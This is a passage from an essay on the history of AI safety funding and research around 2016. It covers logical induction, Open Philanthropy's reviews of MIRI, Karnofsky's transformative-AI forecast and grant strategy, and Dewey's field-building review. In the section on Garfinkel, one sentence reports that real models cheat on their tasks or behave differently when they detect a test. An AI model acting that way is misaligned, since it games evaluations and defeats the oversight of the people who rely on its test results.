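Critch's subject was more abstract. His technical slides, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), are also dated 6 August. They lead into a second, undated set, also titled *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Critch and colleagues), which explains the motivation. There, Critch asks how anyone can reason about a highly capable AI before it exists. One way is to assume that it is good at things. An AI that chooses well roughly follows the theory of rational choice, and one that learns well from evidence roughly follows probability theory. But no comparable theory described a system that reasons well with limited time to think.

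His example was the chance that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7. Someone with a minute to think should say about 10%. After a day of calculation they might say 1%, and eventually zero. They were right to change their estimate even though they had received no new evidence about the world.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Logical Induction*, which appeared the following month, using the 87,653rd digit of π as an example. If that digit is a 7, the fact follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require people to be at least as sure of a statement's consequences as of the statement itself, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as certain of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing the calculation.

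The proposed solution treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Traders buy and sell these shares while a slow process proves theorems. The reasoner sets the prices and has to trade with anyone at those prices, so it loses money if its probabilities are bad.

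Perfect prices would be impossible to compute, so the criterion asks only that no efficient trader can exploit them without limit. Efficient means that the trader's computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days. In Critch's slides the condition for every such trader T is:

MinPWorth(T) > −∞ ⇒ MaxPWorth(T) < +∞

The two quantities are the lowest and highest plausible values of T's holdings, given what the slow process has proved so far. If T's possible losses are bounded, its possible profits must be bounded too. The criterion weakens an older argument for probability theory, which holds that rational people should never accept a set of bets that is certain to lose them money. In his slides, Critch names the criterion after Scott Garrabrant, who, according to MIRI staff, thought of logical induction on his walk to work.

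One consequence is that prices must come to reflect patterns in which statements are true. Critch compared the reasoner to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of brilliant conjectures without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. Suppose the conjectures all turn out to be true, but each is first priced at 50 cents. A trader could buy some, wait for the proofs, double its money and buy more, making unlimited profits while risking only its small original stake. The criterion rules this out, so eventually each new conjecture must be priced close to $1 as soon as Ramanujan states it, even if proving it would take impossibly long. Where there is no usable pattern, similar reasoning pushes prices towards the right frequency, such as 10 cents for the claim that a distant digit of π is 7.

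Another consequence is that the reasoner can think about its own beliefs without falling into paradox. An example is the statement "today's price of this statement is at most 50 cents". A share is worth $1 if the price is 50 cents or less, because the statement is then true, and nothing if the price is higher. The price approaches 50 cents, and no efficient method can predict whether it will be just above or just below.

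Garrabrant and his co-authors also found an algorithm that meets the criterion. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that, for a finite number of traders, there are prices at which the traders mostly trade with one another and take little from the reasoner. The algorithm adds traders over time, so that each one joins before it can earn too much.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, and the limits on how long that takes are very weak.

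### The dispute over MIRI's theory

Taylor's agenda assumed a particular kind of technology, machine learning. Critch's result belonged to MIRI's older "agent foundations" programme, which aimed at a theory of good reasoning that would apply to any kind of AI. MIRI divided its research time between the two agendas. Taylor gave several reasons for working on machine learning, including that there would be less total time for safety research if AGI arrived soon, and that concrete systems are easier to think about.

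Open Philanthropy doubted that the older programme would help. Before making a grant to MIRI in 2016, it had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review recent results. According to its report, the advisers strongly agreed that such work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student. All four advisers had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so they had already chosen a more experimental approach. The verdict was also limited in scope, because only Paul Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed logical induction, which was still unpublished and confidential, and there was too little work on Taylor's agenda to assess.

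One anonymous adviser raised a more specific objection to an earlier MIRI paper, arguing that a system with ideal long-run behaviour could be dangerous today. It can meet that ideal while being certain of something false, as long as it would correct the mistake with more computing time. The adviser also argued that a system can miss some patterns and still be perfectly safe if it represents its uncertainty accurately. The same objection applies to much of what the logical induction criterion guarantees.

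Nate Soares, MIRI's director, replied in September in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016). He agreed that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. He studied logic because it was the simplest setting for studying how to reason without time to work out every consequence, a problem that any general intelligence would face. Real systems would use rules of thumb, but a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method probably won't work either. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, mentions a possible use in AI that learns what people want by watching them. Such an AI should not conclude from a losing chess move that the player wanted to lose, so it needs a model of someone who can't foresee every consequence.

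Soares traced the dispute to two disagreements. He thought it much harder to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he was more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Events have counted against the second view, since the most capable systems came from deep learning, the case in which the advisers expected the theory to be least useful. The first disagreement is unresolved because developers still lack the understanding he wanted and their alignment methods are imperfect.

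MIRI staff reported that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson considered logical induction important. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, a very favourable review of the work by an outstanding, unnamed machine learning researcher was a main reason for a larger grant, although Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still described this kind of work as among the most controversial approaches to AI safety.

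### What became of the work

Taylor's programme at MIRI lasted about a year. She and Patrick LaVictoire, who co-wrote the agenda, had left by the time the Future of Life Institute published *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). MIRI then reduced its work on the agenda because it had found it "less obviously tractable" than its other research, as it explained in *2017 in review* (MIRI, 2018). It still thought the problems were highly important.

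The theoretical programme continued for longer. Garrabrant reorganised it around the difficulties of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and MIRI researchers proved further results about logical inductors. But MIRI rated its public progress in the area that included logical inductors at five out of five for 2016 and only two for 2017. In 2017 it also began research that relied more on programming and experiments. It stopped publishing many of its results, so outsiders had little basis for judging whether the new work was any better.

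In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it made policy and public communication its priorities because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-written Taylor's agenda, and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

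## Open Philanthropy's AI strategy and the movement's priorities

Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI but still considered MIRI's subject, AI risk, important. Three months before the Berkeley conference, it announced that it planned to devote more senior staff time to AI risk in 2016 than to any other cause.

### Which talks belong to 2016

Cari Tuna, one of Open Philanthropy's two main backers, spoke with Will MacAskill in Zellerbach Hall on Saturday afternoon. The EA Forum has a video of their conversation, "Doing philanthropy better", but no video of Nick Beckstead's question session on Sunday. Beckstead and Wiblin's *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat (2018)* is a transcript of a different session, held in San Francisco two years later.

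Helen Toner's talk, "The Open Philanthropy Project's work on AI risk", also comes from a later conference. The EA Forum (2017) lists it with a group of talks dated 3 November 2017, which was the opening day of a conference at Imperial College London, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* (2017). The video's full title names the same conference. Toner described the funder's efforts to build up technical safety research and support early work on strategy and policy. The talk has no published transcript.

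The best evidence of Open Philanthropy's AI strategy in August 2016 comes from two long posts that Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organization, published that May. In one he forecasts how the technology will develop, and in the other he argues for spending money on its risks.

### A one-in-ten chance by 2036

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support a chance of at least 1%.

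He tried to make the forecast possible to check by describing three kinds of AI that would probably count as transformative:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, without their help, where that technology then brought about a change like the industrial revolution.
- AI that could do, unaided and at a similar cost, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half its wages.
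- Surveillance systems, autonomous weapons or other AI technology powerful enough to be the main cause of such a change.

The definition does not require a machine to be conscious or to have every human ability. Karnofsky wanted to include a system that was brilliant at designing experiments and poor at everything else, because it might still change the world. This also made his forecast easier to satisfy than one about AGI.

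Karnofsky admitted that his evidence was thin. The survey he thought most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had asked leading AI researchers when there would be a 10% chance of AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but Karnofsky suspected that most respondents had answered without much thought. The dates might be too early if enthusiasts had been more willing to take part, or too late if respondents had extrapolated from past progress without allowing for the new money and researchers. Comparing the processing power of computers and the brain did not help much either.

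Karnofsky relied more on long technical discussions about recent progress and remaining obstacles with Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He acknowledged that they were early in their careers and unrepresentative of the field, and he could not publish much of what had persuaded him. Outsiders therefore had his probability and a description of how he had reached it, but few of the arguments they would need to check it.

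As of December 2026, the forecast has almost ten years left. AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. They are approaching Karnofsky's first description, although no technology that AI developed on its own has yet transformed the world economy. They are much further from doing the work of most people employed in 2016, because so much of that work is physical.

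Karnofsky offered 10% as a minimum, and progress since then suggests that he could have gone higher, although one outcome can't show whether the number was right. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than a century away, which is now much harder to believe. His three friends were a biased sample, but they worked on deep learning, and their detailed knowledge of it seems to have been more useful than a broader survey of quick guesses.

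### The case for spending money

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability (how much useful work a funder could pay for). Karnofsky applied all three criteria in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

**Importance.** He expected AI to do far more good than harm, through better medical diagnosis, safer roads and faster science. But he saw two ways it could cause a global catastrophe. Authoritarian governments or terrorists could misuse the powerful technologies it made possible, or a capable system could pursue a badly specified goal by means its designers had not foreseen. Such an accident would be hard to prevent because the harmful behaviour might look like cleverness, or appear only in complicated real situations, not in testing. Institutions racing to deploy their systems might also skimp on precautions.

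He considered unemployment and inequality lower priorities for grants because he thought they would develop gradually, leave time to respond and attract other funders.

Karnofsky's impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, since people would take measures against it. He still considered AI an outlier in importance because the stakes were so high, even after discounting for a 10% chance that the work would matter within 20 years. This avoids part of Dylan Matthews's objection from the year before, since 10% is not a tiny probability, but the figure covers only the chance that the technology arrives. Karnofsky gave no figure for the chance of a catastrophe or for how much a grant would reduce it, and Matthews had doubted that anyone could know the latter.

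**Neglectedness.** AI research was well funded and growing, but few people in the field worked on reducing these risks. The organisations that did were mostly connected to effective altruism and had little contact with mainstream machine learning. Elon Musk had been the main funder of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant programme, to which Open Philanthropy also contributed, but he had since turned to OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He conceded that the laboratories might eventually do all the needed work themselves, making his plans unnecessary.

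**Tractability** had long been his main reservation. He used to think that future AI would be so different from present systems that early technical work would be wasted. He gave that argument much less weight once he took seriously the chance that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. Conversations with researchers had also convinced him that some problems were already worth working on. In June he added a link to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". He thought that even if the early research led nowhere, it would train people who might be needed later.

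He planned to fund existing organisations that were ready for money, and technical research through academic centres, workshops or individual researchers. He also planned to fund independent analysis of strategy and policy, and fellowships for people who understood both machine learning and its risks. Because few good opportunities existed yet, he expected the cause to use more staff time than money at first. Open Philanthropy called this approach hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that many grants will fail for the sake of a few very large successes.

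### The danger of careless advocacy

Karnofsky believed a funder could easily make matters worse. He thought efforts to publicise the risks had already contributed to crude and inaccurate press coverage. More of it could lead governments to regulate too early, and researchers who opposed regulation might then become hostile to any discussion of risk. Research that leading scientists had not endorsed could also discredit the subject.

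He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful. It might slow the development of systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He also worried that people paid to study misuse would have an incentive to attract attention to it. But he was willing to fund credible public analysis of whether regulation was advisable, because the subject had already drawn enough attention to make hasty laws a danger. His argument depended on AI systems being fairly harmless, so it weakened as they grew more capable.

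To find out what researchers thought, Karnofsky's team requested 35 conversations with people it did not already know well, and had held 25 by the time he wrote. It looked especially for sceptics but found fewer than it had expected. Most people it spoke to seemed broadly supportive, though few had thought about the subject for long. The conversations made Karnofsky slightly more optimistic, but they are weak evidence of agreement because several prominent researchers whom the team suspected of being very sceptical declined to talk.

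Karnofsky also listed the danger of an "echo chamber", in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced one another's views. The Berkeley programme illustrates the concern, since its speakers included Amodei and Olah, on whose technical judgement he relied, and Dewey and Beckstead from his own staff.

### What had changed his mind

Karnofsky had not always held these views. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, arguing among other things that the organization overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. In his sense, a tool works out an answer and shows it to a person, as a map program suggests a route, while an agent acts on its answer.

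In September 2016, a month after the conference, he explained his change of mind in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had assumed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned that they weren't bothering to explain, and the distinction between tools and agents had seemed a likely one. As he got to know the field, he stopped believing such reasons existed. The reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and reports from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico influenced him.

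He had also come to think better of the people and ideas of effective altruism, and to put less weight on whether a project produced quick, measurable feedback. That last change mattered a great deal for AI, because nobody can count the catastrophes a research grant has prevented the way a charity can count the bed nets it distributes.

Matthews later gave up almost the same assumption, that the silence of experts and institutions was a sign of safety. The assumption was wrong, which removes a reason for dismissing the risk but does not show that the risk is large.

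### The 2016 grants

The first big grant went to the conference's host university within weeks of the event. On 2 September the *EA Newsletter* reported that Open Philanthropy had awarded $5,555,550 to help launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by Stuart Russell. The grant fitted the strategy closely because Russell was a leading AI researcher who could supervise students and whom other academics would take seriously.

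MIRI received $500,000, less than a tenth as much. Open Philanthropy made the grant despite its strong reservations about MIRI's research.

The two AI grants were a small part of the funder's giving in 2016, although Karnofsky made AI his largest commitment of staff time that year. According to Open Philanthropy (2017), donors gave more than $100 million on its recommendation in 2016, not counting gifts to the charities that GiveWell recommends. The two grants together made up at most about 6% of that.

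In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced $30 million over three years for OpenAI, about five times the combined value of the Berkeley and MIRI grants, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Amodei, whose advice had shaped Open Philanthropy's view of the technology, was by then working at OpenAI. Funding his employer was a more serious form of the problem that Karnofsky had called an echo chamber.

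### Dewey's account a year later

Karnofsky had promised to review the decision after about a year. In his 2017 talk, Dewey reported that transformative AI within 20 years still looked plausible. Few other funders had entered the field, and finding useful work had proved somewhat easier than expected. He put the chance of it arriving by 2036 at more than 10%, keeping the original end date so that the prediction would not always be 20 years away.

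Dewey described the strategy as field building. He compared a world in which transformative AI came as a surprise with one in which experts had already spent years studying it and criticising one another's work, and he thought the second much more likely to turn out well. Funders can't test which grants improved the long-term future, but they can track how many good people enter a field. He conceded that growth might be the wrong goal, and a field can grow without solving its problems.

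He divided the risks differently from Karnofsky. His misalignment risks correspond roughly to what Karnofsky called accidents. His strategic risks, which depend on how powerful actors respond to AI, include misuse, arms races, and pre-emptive conflict between actors who may not want to harm anyone. The two kinds of risk are connected because a laboratory in a race has less time and money to spend on safety.

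Dewey was much more confident about how to reduce misalignment. Universities already had people with the right skills, so Open Philanthropy could fund professors, students and workshops. Besides funding Russell's centre, it had made a large grant to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues in Montreal, and it planned a fellowship for doctoral students. It especially wanted research on reward learning, in which a system learns what people want by interacting with them, and on reliability in situations unlike those in training.

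Dewey admitted that AI researchers disagreed widely about how hard alignment would be. Some expected engineers to solve it as a normal part of making AI useful, while others saw many problems that nobody knew how to approach. He argued for building the field anyway, because doing so would be a fairly small mistake if it turned out to be unnecessary.

He had no comparable plan for strategic risks. "We're not really sure how to build this field", he said. The field needed people who understood geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, and no university department trained them. Open Philanthropy was funding Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and experimenting with a few small grants elsewhere.

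In answer to a question, Dewey said he saw no good way to slow AI down, given the money and pressure behind it. He also doubted that safety and capability were separate technologies in a race, because safety researchers needed fairly capable systems to study. He was enthusiastic about a joint project in which OpenAI and DeepMind had trained a system on people's ratings of its behaviour. Developers later made this method a standard part of training chatbots, which supports his judgement that the research was promising. But the method also made AI products much more useful, so it probably sped up the race that worried him.

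### Did AI become a higher priority?

AI was clearly gaining support as a priority in the movement, and this began before the Berkeley conference. In a 2018 conversation, Beckstead and Wiblin discussed a distinct shift since 2012 towards existential risk and the long-term future. Wiblin remarked that few of the arguments for it were new. Karnofsky's case was partly new because he was also responding to recent progress in deep learning and to what he had learned about researchers' opinions.

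Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records two new sources of grants in 2017: the Long-Term Future Fund and a programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had joined a panel at the 2016 conference remotely, funded the programme.

Yet AI had not displaced the movement's older causes. Global poverty remained the most popular single cause in community surveys in the first years after the conference, even as support for AI grew. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated in 2018 that about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants targeted AI risk, though it is unclear whether he was counting grants or dollars.

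Garfinkel thought that even this level of interest needed better arguments. In *How Sure Are We About This AI Stuff?*, a talk at EA Global in London, he accepted that AI would probably be very important but argued that this alone was no reason to work on it. Someone in England in the 1780s might have foreseen the industrial revolution and still not have known how to improve its long-term results. People who worked on AI for the sake of the distant future needed some reason to think their efforts would have lasting effects.

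He also thought that the best-known arguments about catastrophic accidents relied too much on abstract thought experiments, and that too few people had examined them critically. He wanted more scrutiny but did not call for the work to stop. Researchers have since answered part of this criticism by observing real models that cheat on their tasks or behave differently when they detect signs of a test. His question about lasting effects is harder to answer with experiments. It applies directly to Dewey's plan, which measured the growth of a field because no one could measure the field's influence on the future.

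Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, which funds the strategy, has become a much larger donor. It had granted over $1.7 billion by August 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Cari Tuna*, and Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts the couple's giving through it at more than $5 billion. Both totals include global health, farm animals and other causes, so they don't show how the funder's priorities have shifted.

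Open Philanthropy's public position has changed less than its budget. In a November 2025 newsletter, Open Philanthropy (2025) pointed readers to posts by its chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, on why it funds work both to realise AI's benefits and to reduce its risks. Karnofsky had insisted on the same combination in 2016. Berger and Liz Givens had also written that AI safety needed more philanthropy. Karnofsky had worried in 2016 that well-funded laboratories might leave him nothing useful to fund, but nine years later the organisation was still looking for other donors to join it.
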